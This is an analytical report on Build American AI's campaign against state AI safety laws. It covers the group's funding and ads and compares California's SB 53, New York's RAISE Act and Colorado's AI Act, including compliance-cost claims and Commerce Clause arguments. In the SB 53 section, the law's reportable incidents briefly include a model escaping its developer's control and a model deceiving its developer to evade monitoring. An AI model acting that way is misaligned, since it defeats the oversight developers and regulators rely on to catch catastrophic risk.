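# Build American AI's case against state AI safety laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Colorado AI Act

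## The campaign and the three state laws it opposes

Build American AI is an American nonprofit that campaigns for one federal standard on artificial intelligence in place of separate state laws. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The group started in October 2025 as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It calls the present situation, in which each state writes its own AI rules, a "patchwork".

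California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state replaced before it took effect, dealt with discrimination where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A slogan against state rules covers all three laws, but they differ so much that a strong argument against one may barely apply to another.

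### Money and advertising

Leading the Future, the super PAC, spends on candidates, while Build American AI, the nonprofit, runs issue advertising aimed at Congress and the states. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, the new nonprofit planned to spend eight figures on advertising by the following spring, and the super PAC had already announced $100 million in fundraising.

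Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that need not disclose its donors, though the super PAC Leading the Future must disclose its own. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* traced at least $50 million of the super PAC's money to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The super PAC's filings also show that it transferred $500,000 to Build American AI by the end of 2025. That would cover only a small part of an eight-figure budget, and the source of the rest is not public.

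In November 2025 Leading the Future launched a $10 million campaign to press Congress for a national policy that overrides state laws, TechCrunch reported. Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, confirmed that the group supports preemption even without new federal consumer protections specific to AI. Leamer thinks existing law on matters such as fraud and product liability is enough, and that courts can deal with harms after they occur. Leamer had earlier advised Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, and worked at the Republican digital firm Targeted Victory, according to Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*. By the end of August 2026 Build American AI had $50 million in the bank, by its own account. It was also starting its own super PAC and preparing a campaign to defend data centers, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and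 Wisconsin.

The group also cites popular support from more than 500,000 people it calls "grassroots" advocates. Transformer found that the group had recruited them mainly through paid ads on Google and Meta. By early March 2026, the sign-up ads had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about a dollar per name. The ads asked people to give their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". The names probably belong to real people, but clicking on such an ad is weak evidence of what someone thinks about preemption.

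Some of the ads could be mistaken for calls to regulate AI. One said that "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to support President Trump's call for a national standard. Others opposed "state-by-state AI rules". When Transformer checked, neither the group nor its affiliates had said in detail what the national standard should contain, and the group's template letter asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

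The AI developer Anthropic funds the other side, as the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which favors stricter rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the industry's gifts to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million. That total overstates what opponents of state laws have to spend, because it includes Anthropic's donations as well as those from Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman.

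Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* reported. The group spent $1 million on a single ad attacking Bores over his past work at the data firm Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*.

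### California: SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. He had vetoed the state's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to design a framework for the most advanced models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classifies companies by computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup that builds a product on another company's model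 falls into neither category.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

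Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

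Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, respond to the results, protect their models from theft and use outside evaluators. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

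Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalize it for departing from them. The law does not require permission to release a model or set a level of risk above which release is illegal. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers and is at most $1 million per violation.

Two provisions of SB 53 are directly relevant to the complaint about a patchwork of laws. California may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The act also bars the state's cities and counties from adopting their own safety rules for frontier AI.

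### New York: the RAISE Act before and after amendment

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), based coverage on spending rather than revenue. It applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. It also covered some smaller models made by "distillation", in which a developer uses a larger model to help train a smaller one.

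Beyond disclosure, the bill required a large developer to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also barred the developer from deploying a model that would create such a risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to block a release on that ground, or sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A judge would then have had to decide how much risk from an AI model is reasonable, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

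The June bill was awaiting the governor's decision when Leading the Future singled out Bores in November 2025. Bores described it to Tech Brew as a light-touch rule under which companies design a safety plan and stick to it. That description understates the June bill, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, but it fits the law New York eventually enacted.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Lawmakers had already committed to amending it, according to the National Law Review. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

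The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the whole text with one modeled closely on SB 53. It dropped the ban on risky releases and the separate duty to install safeguards, and it adopted California's two thresholds for coverage. Maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law became stricter in a few respects. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to more than 50, and developers below the revenue threshold, some of whom the June bill left out, must now publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

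The RAISE Act still differs from SB 53 in some ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Large developers must file a statement of ownership every two years with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs. The office can write further reporting rules, so the two states' requirements could diverge further. The RAISE Act has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower chapter. Like SB 53, it does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

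### Colorado: a law against discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, classifies systems by what they do and has no compute threshold. It defines a "high-risk" system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, meaning a decision on education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. This definition covers even a simple program that ranks job applicants, but it covers the most powerful model in the world only if someone uses it for one of these decisions.

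The Colorado AI Act addresses "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. It extends civil-rights and consumer law to automated decisions. It does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so evidence about catastrophic risk neither supports nor undermines it.

The Colorado AI Act required both the developers of the systems it covered and the businesses that used them, called deployers, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers also had to give their customers documentation on training data, testing and known limitations, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had discriminated. Deployers had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. Before a decision, they had to tell the person concerned that AI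 was involved. If the decision was unfavorable, they had to give that person the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. Developers had no exemption for size. So the Colorado act, unlike the two frontier laws, would have applied to small software companies and ordinary employers.

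The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The legislature moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which the AI company xAI is challenging in court.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Colorado AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination in decisions about individuals |
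| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same, plus an ownership filing and a share of the regulator's costs | Reasonable care, documentation, impact assessments, notice and appeal |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 90 days after discovering discrimination |
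| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No figure in the act; a violation is an unfair trade practice |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Never |

### The three arguments

In its recorded remarks, Build American AI talks about California in general and does not name SB 53, but its allies have made a case against the law specifically. The day after Newsom signed it, American Innovators Network published *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), which supported the goal of transparency but warned that "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes" would hurt "Little Tech", Andreessen Horowitz's term for startups and small developers.

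The campaign makes three arguments. The first is that differing state rules impose compliance costs, which small companies are least able to bear. The second concerns interstate commerce. Because AI products cross state lines, the campaign argues, Congress should set the rules for them, not whichever state legislature acts first. The third is competition with China. Josh Vlasto, who leads the super PAC with Zac Moffatt, told TechCrunch, "It's going to slow us in the race against China."

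## The argument from compliance costs

Part of the cost of obeying a law is the same for every company. Someone has to read the statute, work out whether it applies, write the documents and keep the records. That expense takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, gave the example of two imaginary companies, each paying a fixed compliance cost of $200,000 a year. When they tripled that cost, the company with $2 million in revenue went from a 13% operating margin to a 7% loss, while the company with $20 million went from a 22% margin to 20%. Wu and Liu chose the inputs themselves, so the example illustrates the effect of a fixed cost but doesn't measure the cost of any AI law.

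Under this argument, compliance costs grow with each state that passes its own law, because a company selling nationally has to check its product against every state's definitions and paperwork. A commentary in Fortune gives the example of a hiring tool that must meet California's rules on bias testing and recordkeeping, Colorado's rules on impact assessments, and New York City's requirement of an independent bias audit. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small software companies, adds that investors are unlikely to pay for compliance programs, so some founders will abandon a product or stay out of a state. In *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, Day (2025), who directs the American Innovators Network, wrote that big technology companies may be able to absorb the costs of SB 53 but that small labs cannot and may move overseas.

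Supporters of the safety laws accept the argument's first step, that any compliance burden hurts startups more than large incumbents. Salib (2025) agreed with it in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, a defense of the RAISE Act, but objected that the same is true of every law. The argument therefore depends on how much these particular laws cost and which companies have to pay.

### Where the figures come from

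None of the campaign's most quoted figures measures SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The most striking claim concerns PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle startup. According to the Fortune commentary, PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulations, faced a bill of more than $344,000 per project, and has since gone out of business. The numbers come from Wu and Liu, who were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive. They published them in January 2023, before any of the three states had passed its law, and the costs arose in China, Europe and Japan. The $10,000 was the budget for dealing with regulators on one pilot project in a European city, where the final cost was $200,000. The $344,000 is an average across the company's deployments.

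The commentary also credits the simulation of the two imaginary companies to "Harvard Kennedy School researchers". A nearly identical text appeared in Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, which draws on "first-hand experience with PerceptIn", so the anecdote and the research seem to come from the same source.

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, put the annual cost to a small business in California at nearly $16,000. That is close to the $16,377 in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which covers new rules on privacy, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. The agency expected the rules to affect at most 27,659 small businesses. Crenshaw and Richards raise the same concern for 29.2 million small businesses outside the state and give a local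 coffee shop as their example.

Much of the cost has little to do with AI. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, quotes the state's earlier assessment, which put the rules' first-year cost at about $3.4 billion. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2 billion of that and the provisions on automated decisions for $835 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025) found that 65% of small businesses were worried about costs from "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" in states where they were not based. The finding comes from an online survey of 3,870 firms in June 2025. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a single statement covering all three kinds of law, so the result does not isolate worry about AI laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Colorado AI Act were not yet in force, so no respondent could have been reporting the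 cost of complying with them.

The "17 percent overhead" comes from a study for the European Commission, which estimated that an AI product costing €170,000 to develop would cost €29,277 a year in compliance, or about 17%. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) to others applying this rate to all AI spending. The rate holds only for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which the study took to be 10% of the total, and only for companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. CEPS accepted that the costs matter for small firms. A company with no quality management system could pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Colorado's 2024 act is the nearest American parallel to these rules, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not regulate uses such as hiring.

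The projected loss of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion does concern Colorado. It comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a paper by the Common Sense Institute, a research group that supports free enterprise. They assumed that the 2024 act would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services, and entered that increase into a model of the state's economy. The result was about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030, nearly $7 billion less in output (roughly, total business sales) and $4 billion less in GDP.

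The paper calls 1% "highly conservative" and cites scarce data as part of the reason for choosing it. But 1% of all production costs in six industries is a large sum for a law that covers only certain automated decisions. When the paper modeled only the extra spending on human resources, the loss in 2030 was 1,480 jobs.

Their estimates for AI developers vary even more. The model gave 328 fewer jobs with a 17% cut to growth in venture capital, a figure taken from research on Europe's privacy law. It gave 30,359 fewer jobs and $5.5 billion less in GDP with a cut of about 40% to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth. Kyle Shannon, a Denver founder, repeated the larger job and GDP figures in an op-ed in The Colorado Sun. Crenshaw and Richards also extrapolated Colorado's rules to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs.

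Few estimates exist for the frontier laws themselves. Rinehart's *Why New York’s new AI legislation is problematic*, published by AEI, estimates that complying with the RAISE Act, as written before its amendment, would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. Rinehart got these figures by asking leading language models to read the bill and estimate the work involved. The method is crude. When Rinehart tried it on a proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI, estimates from three models ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, while the official estimate was 333.

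Even the top of AEI's range would be a small cost for the companies concerned. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for a lawyer, 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. That is less than 0.06% of $500 million, the revenue above which the heavier duties apply. Even if the estimate were several times too low, the cost would still be minor for such a company.

Developers' actual spending on SB 53 in its first year would be better evidence than any projection. Wu and Liu point out that accounting standards let companies leave compliance costs out of their reports when the amounts are not material, so that figure may never become public.

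### A hiring startup under the three laws

Suppose a startup with $20 million in revenue makes software that ranks job applicants. It built the software on another company's model and sells it to employers across the country, including in Colorado.

| Law | Does it reach the startup? | What the startup must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, because the startup has not trained a frontier model | Nothing |
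| RAISE Act as amended | No, for the same reason | Nothing |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | It would have, as a developer | Take reasonable care against discrimination, document the system for customers, report discovered discrimination to the attorney general |
| SB 26-189, Colorado's replacement | Yes, from January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it | Document the system for customers, tell them about material updates, keep records for three years |

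Under the replacement law, the documentation must cover the tool's intended uses, its known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as the startup knows them, the tool's limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), employers that buy the tool must tell applicants in advance that they use it, explain a rejection within 30 days, let the applicant correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

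This is real work for a small company. According to Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), most vendors do not yet supply such documentation as standard in their contracts. The law also voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of the software. But enforcement is fairly mild. Only the attorney general can sue, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before it can be sued.

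The startup must also follow hiring rules in California and New York City, so the complaint about multiplying requirements fits it well. If California's privacy rules covered it too, they would cost it $16,377 a year by the state's estimate, or about 0.08% of its revenue. But none of these costs comes from SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the startup would save nothing directly if Congress overrode both.

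### Revenue thresholds and downstream developers

Safety advocates answer the small-firm argument by pointing to the thresholds. Salib argued that very few startups could reach the $100 million spending threshold in the RAISE Act as it then stood, and that those with such budgets can afford to write a safety plan. Supporters of the California bill made a similar case in *SB 53 FAQs*, which put the cost of a training run large enough to be covered by the bill at high tens of millions of dollars.

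As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will gradually cover smaller companies. But SB 53 and the current RAISE Act require a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cheaper computing doesn't change that limit.

Opponents answer that the thresholds exempt small companies only from direct duties. Most small firms use AI built by others. In the Chamber's survey, only 8% of those using AI relied mostly or entirely on tools they had developed themselves. If a law makes a large developer hold back a model, other firms can't build on it.

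Anyone can download and modify an open model, so its developer cannot control later uses. For this reason, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, argued against the RAISE Act in June 2025 that a duty to foresee and prevent misuse would be impossible to meet and would amount to "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York.

The objection was persuasive against the June 2025 bill, which required safeguards and banned unreasonably risky releases. The amendment dropped both provisions, so a large developer can release an open model even though it cannot control how others later use it.

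New York's computing threshold counts the original training run, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. But if a startup fine-tunes a very large open model, it is unclear whether the first developer's computing counts toward the startup's total. If it does, the startup would be a frontier developer and would have to file the basic reports, though not the framework. Clearer drafting could settle this without preemption.

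Large companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation. The App Association cites Apple, which delayed AI features in Europe over the Digital Markets Act, and Meta, which held back models there because it found European regulation unpredictable. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that demands much more of Apple than publishing a safety plan would. The examples show how a rule aimed at a large company can hurt small ones, but they are weak evidence that SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act will do so.

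### How far the state laws differ

The patchwork claim usually begins with a count of bills. According to the Fortune commentary, states introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, and at least 145 became law. Companies do not have to comply with the roughly seven in eight that failed. The laws that passed also do not all regulate the same companies. Young and colleagues found that more than 40 states had AI laws on specific topics such as deepfakes or music copyright, while only four had a broader framework.

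Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have comparable frontier safety laws. Salib argued in June 2025 that one such law could not create a patchwork, and that later states would probably copy it because copying is easier than drafting a new one.

New York largely did. Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Concern about compliance had already changed the law by the time she signed the final version.

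New York's law still differs from California's in setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, called the result "another unique state standard". Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require them.

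SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed, contained both a 72-hour deadline and annual outside audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California dropped both ideas, and their return elsewhere supports the campaign's warning that states' rules will not stay aligned for long.

These differences still cost far less than 50 separate regimes would. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in both California and New York, and one audit can cover a company's practices nationwide. Crenshaw and Richards themselves describe national businesses as "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". If so, a frontier developer pays roughly what it costs to meet the strictest rule on each point, plus some extra filing. Illinois's audits may well be the largest expense, and the companies paying for them will have more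 than $500 million in revenue.

Laws on automated decisions are harder to reconcile, because they differ over which systems they cover and what a company must do about them. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes some states narrowing their first AI laws while others blocked or expanded theirs. The patchwork complaint is strongest for these laws, and their differences affect the hiring startup far more than they affect a frontier developer.

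### Colorado's delays, repeal and replacement

When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in 2024, he warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime". A month later, he and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised in a joint letter to overhaul it, citing companies' complaints, according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024).

The overhaul took two years. Legislators tried to amend the act in their regular 2025 session and failed. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), Weiser asked them to delay the act by a year, warning of "unintended and unfortunate consequences" for Colorado companies. That August he said publicly that the law could push businesses elsewhere, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). Legislators met in a special session the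 same year and again failed to agree on a rewrite.

After xAI sued in April 2026, the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement. Within weeks, the legislature passed SB 26-189 by a large majority. The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, but kept notices, explanations, corrections and human review.

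Consumer advocates saw the new law as a loss. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements" and exempted many industries likely to use automated decisions. The law also gives people no right to sue. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program can still learn that software was involved and ask for a review, but the law no longer requires the employer to test the program for bias.

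Polis and Weiser both thought the 2024 act too burdensome, but they disagreed about preemption. Polis supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, while Weiser opposed it, warning in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that a long and sweeping moratorium could give immunity to companies that use AI to cause harm. Colorado's experience is good evidence that a state can write an AI law its own leaders find unworkable. It is also evidence that a state can fix such a law without Congress, although Colorado did so only after two years of uncertainty for companies, a lawsuit and federal pressure.

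Opponents of the 2024 act also claim that it drove companies out of Colorado. Shannon's op-ed says the act helped start a "tech-exodus", citing a 2026 report by the Colorado Chamber Foundation. *Entrepreneurs Flocked to Colorado. Now Red Tape Is Driving Some Away* (Tucker-Smith, 2026) describes what is probably the same report, which estimated that Colorado had lost workers from about 98 firms since 2019, through relocations and failed attempts to attract new sites.

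That count starts in 2019, five years before the AI act passed, and includes firms that never came to the state. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) lists labor and environmental rules alongside AI regulation among the reasons startups were leaving. The act never took effect, so no company left because of what it had actually paid to comply. Some may have left in anticipation, which is plausible given the warnings from the governor and the attorney general. But a single total since 2019 cannot show whether departures rose after the act passed.

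## The argument from interstate commerce

Build American AI and its allies make two claims about interstate commerce. The first is a policy claim that Congress should set the rules for AI and override state laws, because companies sell AI nationwide. The second is a constitutional claim that some state AI laws are already invalid, even if Congress never acts. Congress clearly has the power to preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it is much less clear that they are already unconstitutional.

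The policy claim usually rests on a comparison with older national industries. Thierer, of the think tank R Street Institute, pointed out in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that Congress has overridden state rules on aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. In its lawsuit against Colorado, xAI likens AI to the internet, railways and highways, which it argues need one national scheme so that users can tell what the law requires (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

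But Congress also created federal safety regulators for aviation, rail, and food and drugs, so federal rules replaced state ones. Nathan Leamer would accept preemption without any new federal protections specific to AI. The comparison is a good argument for a federal AI safety law, but a poor one for removing the state laws and relying on general law.

### Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument

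The fullest version of the constitutional claim comes from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders help fund Leading the Future. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, start from the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read into it an unwritten limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. It has three parts:

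- A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to help its own.
- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders (the extraterritoriality principle).
- A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" relative to the law's local benefits.

The last of these is Pike balancing, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Arizona had required growers to pack and label cantaloupes in a way a state official approved, even for fruit going to other states. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because Arizona's interest in the packaging was slight and the burden on out-of-state sales was heavy.

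Perault and Ramaswamy set aside discrimination against out-of-state companies, since few AI bills openly favor local ones. Their examples are the RAISE Act before it was amended, the Colorado AI Act, and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. They do not discuss SB 53.

Build American AI's main complaint is that the state laws reach conduct outside the states that passed them. A developer that trained a model in Washington State and signed no contracts in New York could still be liable under the RAISE Act if another company used the model for a service in New York. The act would also require a company in Seattle or Austin to publish information about safety decisions its staff made there.

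Build American AI then argues that AI developers can't escape these burdens as other businesses can. A developer can't reliably leave a state, because customers may take its model there and anyone can download an open model. It can't separate its operations by state, because a safety protocol describes the whole model, and a version about New York alone would probably break the law. It often can't pass the cost on to consumers either, because many AI products are free and there is "no price to raise".

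Perault and Ramaswamy would have Congress govern the development of models while states police harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination. The Colorado AI Act addresses discrimination, which they would leave to the states, but they object to it because nothing in it limits it to conduct or sales in Colorado. The two frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, regulate developers directly, which they would leave to Congress. Their argument therefore applies most clearly to these two laws, which cost small companies the least.

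### National Pork Producers Council v. Ross

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, is an obstacle to this argument. The Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The producers alleged that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2%, or more than $13 per pig, and cost the industry $290 million to $348 million. Perault and Ramaswamy call the 9.2% a price increase, but it was the alleged increase in production costs.

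The producers lost on extraterritoriality because the Court refused to strike down a law merely for having large effects in other states. Many ordinary state laws have such effects in a national market. The Court left open whether a state may directly regulate transactions by people with no connection to that state.

Justice Gorsuch and two others would have abandoned Pike balancing, while the other six justices wanted to keep it. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan agreed with Gorsuch that the burden was too small to need weighing. Farmers could change all their operations, separate the pork meant for California, or stop selling there, and many could pass some of the cost to consumers. Chief Justice Roberts and three others dissented and would have let the case go ahead.

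The American Innovators Network, which is on the campaign's side, has received cautious advice about what remains of the argument. In *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter advised it that courts rarely accepted Pike claims even before *Ross*, and that compliance costs alone are no longer enough. The best targets now are laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state or separating its production, and whose costs it cannot pass on. The table applies those tests to the two frontier laws as they now stand.

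| Way to limit the burden | Pork producer in *Ross* | Developer with over $500 million in revenue that sells access to its model | Smaller frontier developer that gives away an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | Rebuild all pig housing | Publish a framework and file reports | Publish basic reports and disclose incidents |
| Separate operations by state | Yes, at a cost | No, since the framework covers the whole model | No |
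| Leave the state | Yes | Yes, by blocking users there and losing the sales | Not reliably, since others can copy the model |
| Pass on the cost | In part | Yes, to paying customers | No |

Large developers can't separate their paperwork by state, but they have little need to, because publishing a document for California does not change the product that a customer in Texas receives. If 20 developers each spent $283,000, the top of the range implied by AEI's estimate for the original RAISE bill, the total would be about $5.7 million. That is about 2% of the lowest cost the pork producers alleged in their unsuccessful claim.

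The smaller developer of an open model has a better claim, because it has no practical way to avoid the laws. Arnold & Porter consider the law on this point unsettled. A court might treat giving a model away as just one business method, which the Constitution does not protect. Even if the court rejected that view, the developer's duties under both laws are light, so it would struggle to show a "clearly excessive" burden.

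Opponents reply that pork is the wrong comparison. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that farmers can afford to build new pens for California, but that a developer cannot train a second frontier model for one state. This would be a serious objection to a law that dictated how to train a model, and it had some force against the original RAISE bill, which could have blocked a release. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act leave decisions about training and release to the developer.

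Extraterritoriality is an especially weak objection to SB 53. According to xAI's complaint, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the state is largely regulating companies based there. New York has to rely more on the models' use within the state. Arnold & Porter thinks states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders. The firm sees more risk where a law reaches work done elsewhere that has little effect in the state.

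Legal scholars have also challenged the assumption that online products must be the same everywhere. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state a user is in. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog opposes the Trump administration's plan to sue states over AI laws and similarly argues that platforms can now adapt their products to each state's rules. This answers the claim that a developer cannot leave a state, at least for models it runs on its own servers, but not for open models.

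Kalen (2026), in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Dormant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries*, would go further and drop both the extraterritoriality principle and Pike balancing. Courts would ask only whether a state had intentionally discriminated against outsiders. SB 53 would be almost impossible to challenge under that test, because its heaviest duties fall on California's own companies.

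Some critics of state regulation are already looking for another legal theory. The Cato Institute's *Obstruction Doctrine* proposes asking whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. It argues that this new doctrine matters partly because *Ross* narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause.

### Do the laws make anyone safer?

Pike balancing also requires a court to consider a law's benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy think the RAISE Act has almost none, because it imposes "complex, costly administrative procedures" without any provision that strengthens protection against harmful AI. A malicious developer could complete every procedure and still release something dangerous.

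That criticism was wrong about the bill they were describing, which required safeguards and banned unreasonably risky releases. They quote the safeguards requirement, and they describe the possibility of a blocked release as a bigger threat to small developers than compliance costs. Their criticism fits the amended act better, because the amendment that reduced the law's burden also removed its most direct protections.

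The remaining requirements in both states are mainly about disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this approach partly to the fight over California's vetoed SB 1047, after which state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less. Supporters such as Alex Bores want to make companies stick to their own safety plans. Without the threat of a penalty, a company could publish a plan and quietly abandon it when a competitor released a better model.

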